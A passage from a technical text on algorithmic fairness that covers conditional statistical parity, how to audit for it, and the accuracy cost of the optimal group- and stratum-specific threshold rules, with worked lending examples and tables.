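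The split gives a sensible result when a factor is unrelated to the protected attribute. When Žliobaitė and colleagues used race as the factor in the Adult income records, it explained none of the gap between men and women, while working hours and age explained some of it. *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) describes the same method at greater length.

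### Scores and amounts

When the output is a loan amount or a risk score, comparing averages can miss large differences in treatment. Suppose a lender offers every woman in a stratum 10,000, but offers half the men 5,000 and the other half 15,000, so that both groups average 10,000. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. In this example the distance is 5,000, because every man's offer would have to move by that much.

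They then combine the distances D(ℓ) across strata:

disparity = (Σ Q(ℓ) × D(ℓ)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Q(ℓ) is the weight of stratum ℓ. With p = 1 this is a weighted average, and as p grows it approaches the largest distance in any stratum. For yes-or-no decisions the Wasserstein distance is the difference in approval rates, so p = 1 with population weights gives the average gap of Xu and colleagues. Both teams also use such measures as penalties during training.

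Ghassemi and colleagues propose a second measure, which is harder to interpret than the weighted average. It matches men's records to women's and assigns an infinite penalty to any match between different strata. If incomes are distributed differently among men and women, some matches must cross strata, so the measure is infinite for any classifier. People want a conditional criterion for exactly this situation. Ghassemi and colleagues instead compute a version with a large finite penalty and plot normalised values. Under this version, a classifier in perfect conditional parity can still score above zero.

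### Noise in small strata

Suppose a stratum contains 50 men and 50 women, and the lender approves each applicant with probability one half, regardless of sex. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance difference, is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

or 10 points. A gap of 20 points or more will appear in about 6% of such strata with no discrimination at all. Real discrimination is correspondingly hard to see. If the lender truly favours men by 10 points, a test at the 5% level will miss it about five times out of six. Getting the standard error down to 2 points takes 1,250 people from each group in the stratum.

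Averaging gaps across strata does not necessarily reduce the effect of chance. The average gap of Xu and colleagues ignores signs, so chance differences do not cancel. A perfectly fair lender with strata of this size will show an average gap of about 8 points, whether it has 20 strata or 2,000. The largest gap is inflated even more, reaching 20 points or more about 70% of the time with 20 such strata. An auditor who splits the same applicants into smaller strata will therefore report a larger disparity even if the decisions are the same, and two companies' figures are comparable only if their strata are of similar size.

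An auditor can compare the average absolute gap with what a fair lender would produce by shuffling the group labels within each stratum, recomputing the average, and repeating this many times. If the actual average is well above the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation. The auditor can also average the signed gaps. If the lender favours men by 10 points in all 20 strata, this average has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the bias is plain. But biases in opposite directions offset each other in the signed average, so it can miss them.

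### The German credit audit

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, applied conditional statistical parity and many other criteria to a single classifier. They trained a logistic regression (a standard formula for estimating probabilities) on the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, to predict who has a good credit score. The dataset contains no single women, so they compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

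Verma and Rubin examined a classifier that predicted a good score for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, and concluded that it violates statistical parity. When they controlled for the amount requested, credit history, employment and age, the rates became 46% for men and 49% for women. They considered this difference minor and concluded that the classifier satisfies conditional statistical parity.

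The evidence for the second verdict is weak. Verma and Rubin do not report which values of the four factors they used or how many applicants shared them. If they had averaged over all strata in proportion to each group's numbers, they would have got 81% and 75% again, so the lower figures must describe a particular kind of applicant. Even if each factor had only three levels, there would be 81 combinations, with an average of about 12 applicants in each before removing the single men. With 50 people per group, the standard error of the difference would be 10 points, and the groups were probably smaller. The three-point difference in women's favour is therefore compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction.

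They also set no tolerance in advance, so failing the six-point gap and passing the three-point gap is purely a matter of judgment. As ratios, the two results are nearly the same (0.93 and 0.94), and both would pass the four-fifths rule.

### Grouping strata

Researchers usually merge small strata. Žliobaitė and colleagues grouped the people in the Adult data on several factors at once with k-means clustering, which sorts similar records into a chosen number of clusters. They tried between 5 and 16 clusters. The grouping should not depend on the protected attribute or the outcome, so they left out sex and income, along with relationship, marital status and occupation, which are closely related to sex.

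Merging strata reduces noise, but it groups people who differ on the legitimate factor. Suppose a lender approves 20% of applicants who earn 20,000 to 30,000 and 60% of those who earn 30,000 to 40,000, regardless of sex. Three-quarters of the women are in the lower band and three-quarters of the men are in the upper one. If an auditor merges the bands, the approval rate is 50% for men and 30% for women, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from the merging. This is Simpson's paradox again, within a stratum. Merging can also hide a real gap, if a bias towards men in one band offsets a bias towards women in the next.

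### Testing with a continuous factor

Conditional statistical parity requires decisions to be independent of group membership once the legitimate factors are known. If the factor takes only a few values, an auditor can test each stratum separately and combine the results. If the factor is continuous, like exact income, Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no test works in general. A test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every possible fair process also detects any given violation at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and flagging 5% of lenders at random.

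No two applicants have exactly the same income, so an auditor cannot compare men and women whose incomes match. Suppose a lender discriminates against women, and the auditor has its records. A different lender could have produced the same records by deciding on income alone. Its approvals would have to change erratically with income, so that someone at 30,412 is approved and someone at 30,413 is refused, and the share of women among its applicants would have to change just as erratically. That second lender satisfies conditional statistical parity. No finite set of records can distinguish the two lenders, so a test that nearly always clears the second will nearly always clear the first. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (2020) extends this result to cases where only the factor, here income, is continuous, which covers yes-or-no decisions about two groups.

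Testing becomes possible once we rule out such behavior, which nobody expects of lenders or populations. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* assumes that rates cannot change wildly with the factor. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) uses the same kind of assumption to justify shuffling labels within narrow bands. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes instead that the relationship moves in one direction, which is often plausible in lending, where approval rates tend to rise with income. An auditor who knows how the share of women varies with income can also use the conditional randomization test, which *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) calls a prominent strategy. The test redraws each applicant's sex at random according to that share and checks whether the real data look unusual compared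 with the redrawn copies.

An audit with a continuous factor always relies on an assumption about smoothness or shape, even if the auditor doesn't state it. For example, dividing income into bands and testing each one assumes that little changes within a band.

Ritov and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 98,441 car insurance quotes for one fictitious driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, varying only the postal code. They tested whether the quotes depended on an area's share of minority residents after controlling for risk, measured by the insurers' claim payments per insured car. Their kernel test removes what risk predicts about quotes and about minority share, then checks whether the remainders are related. It has to estimate those predictions from the data, and *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that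 a reliable test is easy to build only when they are known.

In California the test rejected independence for seven of nine insurers, with p-values below 0.001 (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if independence held). The exceptions were Mercury, at 0.925, and Berkshire Hathaway, at 0.488. Ritov and colleagues then replaced the minority share with a yes-or-no label for whether the state officially defined an area as "underserved", as it did for 145 of 1,648 postal codes. Progressive's p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.365. When they instead labelled areas by whether the minority share exceeded a cutoff, Progressive's p-value was 0.698 at a cutoff of 30%, 0.002 at 40% and 0.110 at 70%, so a company that can choose the cutoff can change the test's result.

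A small p-value also doesn't mean a large gap. For another insurer, Garrison, Ritov and colleagues found that premiums for property damage cover depended on the share of white residents after controlling for risk, with significance at the 0.001 level. Assuming equal numbers of customers in every postal code, they estimated that minority customers paid on average $1.65 more than predicted from their risk and white customers $1.54 less.

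## The most accurate classifier under the constraint

Many rules satisfy conditional statistical parity in the same population. A lender could refuse everyone, draw lots within each income band, or approve the same top percentage of each group's applicants in every band. These rules differ greatly in accuracy, so the accuracy lost to the criterion is measured using the most accurate rule that satisfies it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that this rule compares each person's risk score with a threshold, as the unconstrained classifier does, but may need a different threshold for every group in every stratum.

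### Utility and the single threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues rank rules by what they call immediate utility, which leaves out long-term effects. Let Y be 1 for a person who has the outcome and 0 for anyone else. A positive decision is worth Y and costs a constant c between 0 and 1:

u(d, c) = E[Y d(X) − c d(X)]

In pretrial detention, the first term is proportional to the number of violent crimes prevented and the second to the number of people detained, so c is the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. Nobody knows Y at the time of the decision, but its average among people with the same record X is their risk score p. Substituting p for Y gives

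u(d, c) = E[d(X)(p − c)]

Each positive decision therefore adds p − c on average, which is a gain if the score is above c and a loss if it is below.

For a lender, c reflects how bad a default is compared with a lost customer. If a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, a loan to someone with score p earns p − 4(1 − p) = 5(p − 0.8) on average, so c is 0.8. A lender that only wants to maximize accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, so c is 0.5. The error rate then equals the base rate minus 2u(d, 0.5), so the rule with the highest utility is also the most accurate.

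Without a fairness constraint, each person's contribution to the total is independent of everyone else's, so the lender should approve everyone with p ≥ c and nobody else, whatever their group or stratum. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that this single threshold is also the best rule within any subgroup, and treats it as a definition of fairness.

The argument assumes that the total is the sum of each person's separate contribution. A university that wants a varied class cannot judge each applicant separately, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that their framework fits such decisions less well. It is less of a problem if the cost c differs between people, since each person's score can be compared with their own c.

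### The swap argument

Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates for men and women within each stratum, so if the lender approves one more woman in a stratum, it may also have to approve one more man there. Approval rates can differ between strata, so the lender can solve each stratum separately. It can first find the best rule for a given common approval rate and then choose the rate.

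Suppose the common rate in a stratum is 40%, and the lender approves a woman with a score of 0.4 while refusing another woman in the same stratum with a score of 0.7. Swapping the two decisions keeps women's approval rate at 40%, so parity still holds, and raises the expected number of repaid loans by 0.3. The constant c drops out because the number of loans has not changed. The lender can keep swapping until no refused woman has a higher score than an approved woman. It is then approving the 40% of women with the highest scores, which is a threshold rule. The same argument gives a threshold rule for men, usually with a different threshold.

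Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, apply the swap to whole populations and to rules that approve people with some probability. They sort scores into narrow bins, then lower the chance of approval in one bin and raise it in a higher one, keeping the group's approval rate fixed. This always increases utility, so a rule that randomizes approval over a range of scores can't be the best one.

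They also show that the direction of the threshold depends on what the criterion compares. If it compares the average benefit to each group, and the benefit of a loan depends on whether the borrower repays, the best rule for one group can be to approve the people *below* a threshold. This is because a swap that raises the lender's utility also changes the group's average benefit. A criterion based on approval rates never has this effect.

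Applied to each stratum, the swap argument gives the theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues. Among all rules that satisfy conditional statistical parity, the one with the highest utility is

d*(X) = 1 if p ≥ t(g(X), ℓ(X)), and 0 otherwise

where t is a threshold that depends only on the person's group and stratum. With two racial groups and four bands of prior convictions, a court needs up to eight thresholds. (Corbett-Davies and colleagues set up exactly this case for Broward County, Florida, and estimated that it would raise violent crime by released defendants by 4%.) Other researchers had already used group thresholds to equalise rates, but had not proved that nothing better existed.

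### Choosing the common rate

As the lender raises the common rate in a stratum, it approves the next-highest scorers in each group. Each has a lower score than the one before, so the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) works out the turning point for statistical parity, and the same reasoning holds within a stratum. The lender should keep raising the rate as long as the next approvals bring a gain on average, with each group weighted by its share of the people. When scores have no ties, this means

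w_A × t_A + w_B × t_B = c

where w_A and w_B are the two groups' shares of the stratum. One group's threshold rises above c and the other's falls below it. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive the thresholds explicitly. With two groups, each threshold moves by an amount inversely proportional to the group's size. They prove a version for any number of groups, in which the weighted shifts still sum to zero.

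Suppose that in one stratum the two groups are equally large, the scores of group A are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 and those of group B from 0 to 0.8, and c is 0.5. A single threshold approves 62.5% of A and 37.5% of B, with an error rate of 28.75%. Under parity, the best thresholds are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, which approve 50% of each group, with an error rate of 30%.

If A makes up 80% of the stratum instead, the thresholds become 0.54 and 0.34, and both approval rates are 57.5%. The smaller group's threshold moves four times as far because the lender loses little in total by using a poor decision rule for a few people. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* warns that when a disadvantaged group is small enough, statistical parity can lead the lender to approve so many of its members who can't repay that the group's average credit score falls.

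Threshold rules are still the most accurate if the lender only has to narrow the gap. In the example with equal groups, thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 close half the gap but raise the error rate by only 0.3 points, a quarter of the increase from closing it completely. The increase is small because the first decisions to change are about people with scores close to c, for whom the lender was nearly indifferent. Zeng and colleagues prove that the trade-off curve generally has this shape, with each further step towards parity raising the error rate by at least as much as the last.

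### Scores with ties

The theorem assumes that the risk scores within each stratum have a positive density between 0 and 1, so no sizeable share of people have the same score and every interval of scores contains somebody. The first condition lets the lender reach any approval rate by choosing a threshold, and the two together make the best rule unique. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider the assumption weak because any set of scores would satisfy it after slight smoothing.

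Real scores do have ties, however, especially when a record consists of a few yes-or-no features. If 60 of 100 people share a score, a threshold approves all of them or none, so a lender that needs exactly 20 more approvals has to draw lots among the 60. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* allows for this by defining a threshold rule as one that approves everyone above the threshold, a fixed fraction of those exactly at it, and nobody below. The lottery is as accurate as any other way of picking 20 of the 60, because all of them are equally likely to repay, but two applicants with the same record can get different decisions.

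### A worked example

The best rule uses only each person's score, group and stratum, so a lender needs only the distribution of scores in each group and stratum to calculate the accuracy cost. Wilms and Heitz point out that this distribution is arguably much easier to estimate than each person's score. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) also uses the threshold form to estimate the best trade-off any classifier could achieve.

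Suppose a lender has 400 loan applicants in two income bands, H (high) and L (low), with 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, in each band. Each applicant has either a 0.9 or a 0.3 probability of repaying. The lender wants to maximize accuracy, so c is 0.5, and without constraints it approves everyone at 0.9 and refuses everyone at 0.3. On average, 10% of the people it approves default, and 30% of those it refuses would have repaid.

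| | Score 0.9 | Score 0.3 | Approved, no constraint | Errors | Approved under parity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, group A | 60 | 40 | 60 | 18 | 60 | 18 |
| H, group B | 40 | 60 | 40 | 22 | 60 | 30 |
| L, group A | 20 | 80 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| L, group B | 20 | 80 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| All | 140 | 260 | 140 | 92 (23%) | 160 | 100 (25%) |

Parity already holds in L, where the lender approves 20% of each group. In H it approves 60% of A and 40% of B. It could close that gap by refusing 20 people in A who score 0.9. The chance of an error for each of them would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 16 errors and takes the error rate to 27%. It could instead approve 20 people in B who score 0.3. The chance of an error for each of them would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, which adds only 8 errors and takes the error rate to 25%. Any shared approval rate between 40% and 60% would add more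 than 8 errors, and so would a rate above 60%, because the extra loans would go to people who score 0.3.

The most accurate classifier under conditional statistical parity approves 20 more people in group B, drawn at random from the 60 who score 0.3. On average, 14 of the 20 default. This lowers accuracy by two percentage points. All the additional errors are in group B in stratum H, where the error rate rises from 22% to 30%, while group A's stays at 18%.

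Group B's borrowers in H now default much more often than group A's. Their default rate was 10% (4 of 40), the same as in A, and is now 30% (18 of 60). *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) warns that an institution could meet statistical parity by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a group, to justify discriminating against that group later. The swap argument rules out that kind of choice, because the best rule always takes a group's strongest applicants first. But even the best rule can produce default rates that a later lender might read as evidence against the group.

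If the criterion allows a gap of 10 points in H, the lender needs to approve only 10 more people in B, and the error rate is 24%. Here the first 10 approvals raise the error rate as much as the next 10 would, because all of these applicants have the same score.

### Fewest errors, highest profit, or a fixed number of loans

A lender that wants profit rather than accuracy would close the same gap differently. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so that c is 0.8. Without constraints, the lender makes the same decisions as before. To reach parity, it could approve 20 more people in B who score 0.3, but it would lose an average of 2.5 on each loan, or 50 in total. Refusing 20 people in A who score 0.9 would give up an average of only 0.5 each, or 10 in total. The lender therefore refuses them and approves no one else in B. The approval rate in H is then 40% for both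 groups, which satisfies conditional statistical parity, and the error rate is 27%.

The switch follows from the rule for the common rate. Between approval rates of 40% and 60%, the next approvals in H are one person from A with a score of 0.9 and one from B with a score of 0.3, an average of 0.6. These approvals are worth making only when c is below 0.6.

The lender might also have money for only 140 loans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that maximising repayments with a fixed number of approvals is equivalent to maximising utility for some value of c, which here is 0.6. The lender does best by approving 50 people from each group in H and 20 from each group in L. It then refuses 10 people in A with a 0.9 chance of repaying and approves 10 in B with a 0.3 chance, and the error rate is 26%. Local massaging, a method by Kamiran and co-workers that keeps each stratum's overall approval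 rate unchanged, gives the same result in this example. If the number of loans is not fixed, the lender can reduce the error rate to 25%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that local massaging does not in general produce the best thresholds.

### Rules that may not use group membership

The best rule in the example approves some people in B who score 0.3 and refuses everyone in A with the same score and income band. To apply it, the lender has to know each applicant's group and use it, which the law often restricts. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rule for a lender that knows people's groups in its past data but cannot use them in decisions. They do this for statistical parity, and the result carries over to a single stratum. With c at 0.5, the lender approves an applicant if

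p > 0.5 + s × (q − w_A) / (2 × w_A × w_B)

Here q is the probability, given the rest of the record, that the applicant belongs to group A; p is the risk score calculated without the group; and s is a number chosen to make approval rates equal. An applicant whose record resembles those of group A faces a higher threshold, whichever group they belong to.

Suppose the groups are equally large and s is 0.1. An applicant with q = 0.9 then needs a score above 0.58, and one with q = 0.1 needs a score above 0.42. The lender would refuse a member of group B who has a score of 0.55 and a record typical of A (q = 0.9), but approve another member of B who has a score of 0.45 and a record typical of B (q = 0.1). *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) proves that the best rule of this kind is generally not envy-free, meaning that people can be refused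 while members of their own group with lower scores are approved. The swap argument no longer rules this out, because the lender can't tell which applicants belong to the same group.

A rule that satisfies the constraint without using group membership can't be more accurate than the best rule allowed to use it, since a lender allowed to use group membership can always ignore it. How much accuracy is lost depends on how well the other features identify the group. If they identify it almost perfectly, the most accurate rule without group membership comes close to setting a separate threshold for each group.

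### When parity costs nothing

The accuracy cost is zero when the unconstrained classifier already satisfies the criterion, meaning that in every stratum containing both groups, the same share of each group scores at or above c. When scores have no ties, the cost is zero only in this case, because the unconstrained classifier is the only rule with the highest utility. The total cost is the sum of the strata's costs, weighted by size, and none of them can be negative, so a gap in a single stratum makes the total positive.

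The condition is easier to meet when some people score exactly c. The lender does equally well whether it approves or refuses them, so it can use those decisions to close a gap in approval rates. If the 60 people in group B of stratum H scored 0.5 instead of 0.3, the lender could approve 20 of them and do just as well. The general condition, from Zeng and colleagues, is that at least one of the best unconstrained classifiers meets the constraint.

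Two groups with equal base rates can still have different approval rates under a single threshold. Suppose half of group A scores 0.9 and the other half 0.3, while everyone in group B scores 0.6. Both base rates are 60%, but a threshold of 0.5 approves half of A and all of B. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same effect with two simulated populations that have equal average risk. A single threshold detains more people from the population with more high-risk members.

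Equal base rates aren't necessary either. If half of B scored 0.7 and the other half 0.1, its base rate would be 40%, compared with A's 60%, but the threshold would approve half of each group. The condition reduces to equal base rates within each stratum only when the lender can foresee every outcome, so that all scores are 0 or 1.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues think it unlikely that the shares above the threshold would match exactly in practice. This is true when a stratum's scores lie on both sides of c, but if the legitimate factors predict the outcome well, some strata may lie entirely on one side. If a lender's threshold is 0.8 and everyone in the top income band scores above 0.85, it approves all of them and loses no accuracy to parity there, even if one group's scores are higher. The paper's theorem excludes such strata by assuming that scores cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Whether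 a stratum lies on one side also depends on c. In stratum H of the worked example, a lender with c at 0.2 would approve everyone and one with c at 0.95 would refuse everyone, so neither would lose accuracy by satisfying parity.

### Compared with statistical parity

Statistical parity can reduce accuracy by more than conditional statistical parity does, or by less. Suppose groups A and B have 200 applicants each, with 150 of A's in stratum H and 50 in L, and 50 of B's in H and 150 in L. In both groups, 60% of applicants in H and 20% in L score 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. The unconstrained classifier approves everyone who scores 0.9, so it already satisfies conditional statistical parity and loses no accuracy. Overall, it approves 100 people in A and 60 in B. The most accurate classifier that satisfies statistical parity also approves 40 people in B who score 0.3, which raises the error rate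 from 22% to 26%.

In the reverse case, statistical parity doesn't reduce accuracy but conditional statistical parity does. This can happen when the gaps between the groups cancel across strata. Each stratum again has 100 people from each group. In H, 60 people in A and 40 in B score 0.9. In L, 20 people in A and 40 in B score 0.9. Everyone else scores 0.3. The unconstrained classifier approves 80 of 200 people in each group, so it satisfies statistical parity, with an error rate of 22%. But approval rates differ by 20 percentage points within each stratum, which violates conditional statistical parity. The most accurate way to satisfy it is to approve 20 more people in B in H and 20 more in A in L, which raises the error rate to 26%.

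| Error rate of the best rule | No constraint | Statistical parity | Conditional statistical parity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (A stronger in H, no difference in L) | 23% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A mostly in H, B mostly in L, same scores within strata | 22% | 26% | 22% | 30% |
| A stronger in H, B stronger in L | 22% | 22% | 26% | 26% |

In the first and third rows, both groups have the same distribution across the strata, so any rule that satisfies conditional statistical parity also satisfies statistical parity. A lender bound by conditional statistical parity therefore has fewer rules to choose from, and its best error rate can't be lower than under statistical parity.

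When the groups are distributed differently, as in the second row, neither set of rules contains the other, so either criterion can reduce accuracy more. Requiring both is then much stricter. Three-quarters of group A but only a quarter of group B are in H, so the overall rates can match only if the lender approves the same share of people in H as in L, even though income was supposed to be a legitimate reason to favour high earners. The best rule that meets both criteria approves 60% of everyone, including 80 people in L who score 0.3, and its error rate is 30%.

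## What determines the price of a fairness constraint

In the worked examples, conditional statistical parity left some lenders' accuracy unchanged and lowered others' by four percentage points, although every lender used the best rule available. The loss depends on how many decisions the lender has to change and how sure it was about each one.

Reversing a decision about someone with risk score p raises the chance of an error by |2p − 1|. That is 0.8 for a score of 0.9, 0.4 for a score of 0.3, and zero for a score of 0.5. Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, use this to express the accuracy of any classifier in terms of the unconstrained one:

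accuracy cost = E[ |2p − 1| × (1 if the decision changes, 0 if not) ]

Closing the same gap in approval rates can add few or many errors, depending on the scores of the people whose decisions change. For example, suppose a stratum has 100 people from each of two groups, and the unconstrained classifier approves 60 people in A and 40 in B, all with a score of 0.9. If the other 60 people in B score 0.3, approving 20 of them closes the 20-point gap and adds 8 errors, which is 4% of the stratum. If they score 0.45, approving 20 of them adds only 2 errors, or 1%. If they score 0.05, approving 20 of them would add 18 errors, so the lender does better to refuse 20 of the approved people in A, which adds 16 errors, or 8%.

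### Alignment of outcome and group

A general account of the cost comes from Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*. Their best rule for narrowing the gap in approval rates has the same form as the group-blind rule that Zeng and colleagues later derived. It approves an applicant if

p − c > λ × (q − w_A)

As before, q is the probability, given the record, that the applicant belongs to group A, and w_A is A's share of the population. λ sets how hard the lender pushes towards parity, and it is positive if A gets more approvals. An applicant whose record gives no hint of their group faces the ordinary threshold c. If the record includes the group, q is always 0 or 1, and the rule reduces to one threshold per group.

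Menon and Williamson derive this rule by treating each decision as a guess about the person's group, where an approval means "A" and a refusal means "B". In the stratum above, this guess is wrong for 40% of each group. The gap in approval rates equals one minus twice the average of the two groups' error rates, which here is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Statistical parity therefore requires decisions that identify the group no better than a coin toss, while the lender still needs them to predict repayment well from the same records.

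A lender can't easily satisfy parity and predict repayment accurately if the same features predict both repayment and group membership, which Menon and Williamson call alignment. In the extreme case, everyone in group A repays and nobody in group B does, so no accurate classifier satisfies parity. At the other extreme, the features that predict repayment don't predict group membership, so the unconstrained classifier already satisfies parity and the constraint doesn't reduce accuracy. In between, the lender loses no accuracy by requiring the level of parity that the unconstrained classifier already achieves. Requiring more parity reduces accuracy by an amount that depends on how often a high chance of repaying coincides with a high chance of belonging to A.

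Only alignment around the threshold matters, because there is no gap to close where both groups lie entirely on the same side of c.

Under conditional statistical parity, the loss of accuracy depends only on how strongly the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership within each stratum. Income band may predict both repayment and group membership, but if the strata are income bands, it is the same for everyone in a stratum and can't contribute to a gap there. This is why the criterion often reduces accuracy less than statistical parity does, except when the association between outcome and group runs in opposite directions in different strata.

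### A floor from base rates

Even with perfect foresight, a lender has to make errors to satisfy parity if base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on those errors. Call the groups' base rates b_A and b_B, their error rates e_A and e_B, and the common approval rate r. A group's approval rate can differ from its base rate only through errors, since each false positive adds an approval and each false negative removes one. So |b_A − r| is at most e_A, and |b_B − r| is at most e_B. By the triangle inequality, the distance from b_A to b_B is no longer than the route through r:

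|b_A − b_B| ≤ |b_A − r| + |r − b_B| ≤ e_A + e_B

The two error rates must therefore sum to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group must have an error rate of half that gap or more. If the criterion permits a gap of δ in approval rates, the same steps show that the error rates must sum to at least |b_A − b_B| − δ.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* describes a hypothetical bank with mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. The base rates are 33.3% and 10%, so under statistical parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 23.3%. A bank that could foresee every outcome could reach this minimum by approving a third of each group, which would produce no errors about experienced workers but would approve 467 young workers who wouldn't repay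 on time. It could also reach the minimum by approving 10% of each group, which would produce no errors about young workers but would refuse 1,400 experienced workers who would have repaid. Under either policy, one group's error rate is 0% and the other's is 23.3%, but the first policy makes errors on 5.8% of all applications and the second on 17.5%.

The theorem weights the groups equally, whatever their size. As Zhao and Gordon point out, the overall error rate can be small while the error rate for a minority group is large. The overall error rate must be at least the smaller group's share times the gap in base rates, which here is 0.25 × 23.3% = 5.8%.

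Requiring equalized odds as well is much more expensive. A group's approval rate is

b × (approval rate of repayers) + (1 − b) × (approval rate of defaulters)

Suppose repayers are approved at the same rate in both groups, and so are defaulters, but the groups have different shares of repayers. The groups' overall approval rates can then match only if repayers and defaulters are approved at the same rate, which means the decision carries no information about repayment. In one version of the mortgage example, the bank approves 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group. This meets both criteria, but 41% of the bank's decisions are wrong, compared with 27.5% if it refused everyone.

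### The floor inside a stratum

Conditional statistical parity imposes a common approval rate within each stratum, so the triangle inequality applies there too:

e_A(ℓ) + e_B(ℓ) ≥ |b_A(ℓ) − b_B(ℓ)|

Adding up the strata gives a floor for the overall error rate:

error rate ≥ Σ P(ℓ) × m(ℓ) × |b_A(ℓ) − b_B(ℓ)|

P(ℓ) is the stratum's share of the population and m(ℓ) is the smaller group's share of the stratum.

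In the lending example, half of all applicants were in the high-income band H, where the base rates were 66% for A and 54% for B. In the low-income band, the two groups had equal base rates. The floor is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 12% = 3%, well below the 25% error rate of the best classifier under the constraint.

The floor is so far below the true figure because it leaves out errors that offset each other. Under parity, the lender approved 60 people from group B in H, of whom 18 would default, and refused 40, of whom 12 would have repaid. That makes 30 errors, but the floor counts only six, because the approval rate of 60% is six points above the base rate of 54%. The floor is exact only if all of a group's errors are of one kind, which happens with perfect foresight but rarely with real risk scores.

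The floor also applies to the error rate rather than the accuracy cost. The unconstrained classifier in the example already had an error rate of 23%, so a floor of 3% doesn't show how much parity adds to the error rate.

Parity can reduce accuracy even when the floor is zero. In the earlier example, both groups had a base rate of 60%, but half of A scored 0.9 and half 0.3, while everyone in B scored 0.6. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate way to equalize approval rates is to refuse half of B, which raises the overall error rate from 30% to 35%.

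A simple ceiling on the cost is often more useful. The lender can always close the gap in a stratum by giving the smaller group the approval rate of the larger one. This changes decisions for m(ℓ) times the gap in approval rates, and each changed decision adds at most one error. The accuracy cost is therefore at most

Σ P(ℓ) × m(ℓ) × |gap in approval rates in ℓ|

In the lending example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 20% = 5%, compared with a true cost of 2%. It needs only the existing classifier's decisions, not risk scores or outcomes. It assumes that the lender is allowed to use group membership.

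### The trade-off curve

Few decision-makers insist on exact parity, so it is more useful to know how much accuracy is lost at each degree of parity. Zeng and colleagues define the trade-off function T(δ) as the lowest error rate of any classifier whose gap is at most δ, which is called the slack.

To find points on the curve, the lender can minimize

error rate + λ × gap

The multiplier λ is the amount of extra error the lender will accept to reduce the gap by one unit. At λ = 0, the best choice is the unconstrained classifier. As λ rises, the thresholds move apart and the gap shrinks. For statistical parity with two groups and c = 0.5, each group's threshold moves by λ divided by twice the group's share of the population.

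The stratum from the earlier example has two equally large groups, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 in A and from 0 to 0.8 in B.

| Permitted gap | Multiplier λ | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points (no constraint) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 28.75% |
| 20 points | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 28.80% |
| 10 points | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 29.20% |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 29.55% |
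| 0 points | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30.00% |

The multiplier is the slope of the curve. At exact parity it is 0.10, so allowing one more point of gap would lower the error rate by about 0.1 points. At a gap of 20 points, allowing one more would lower it by only 0.02 points. Closing the last five points of the gap raises the error rate by 0.45 points, out of a total increase of 1.25, while closing the first five raises it by only 0.05.

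Zeng and colleagues prove that the curve is convex for a broad class of measures, but it need not be as smooth as this one. When many people share a score, it is made of straight segments that meet at kinks. Menon and Williamson warn that their convexity proof covers the difference between approval rates but not the ratio, which the four-fifths rule uses.

Conditional statistical parity has one gap per stratum, so the user has to decide how to distribute the slack. With a separate tolerance for each stratum, each has its own curve and multiplier, and relaxing the rule saves the most errors in the stratum with the largest multiplier. With a single limit on the average gap, the most accurate classifier uses up the slack where parity adds the most errors. Suppose that closing the gap adds 0.1 errors per changed decision in one income band and 0.8 in another. The lender would start by closing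 the gap in the first band and might leave a large one in the second. An average tolerance therefore causes fewer errors than separate tolerances, but people in the second band bear the remaining disparity.

### The price of fairness in allocation

Operations researchers use "price of fairness" for something different. In a 2011 paper with that title, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis studied how to divide resources among several parties. They compared the highest total benefit that any division could achieve with the total under a fair division, and defined the price of fairness as the relative loss:

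(highest total − total under the fair division) / highest total

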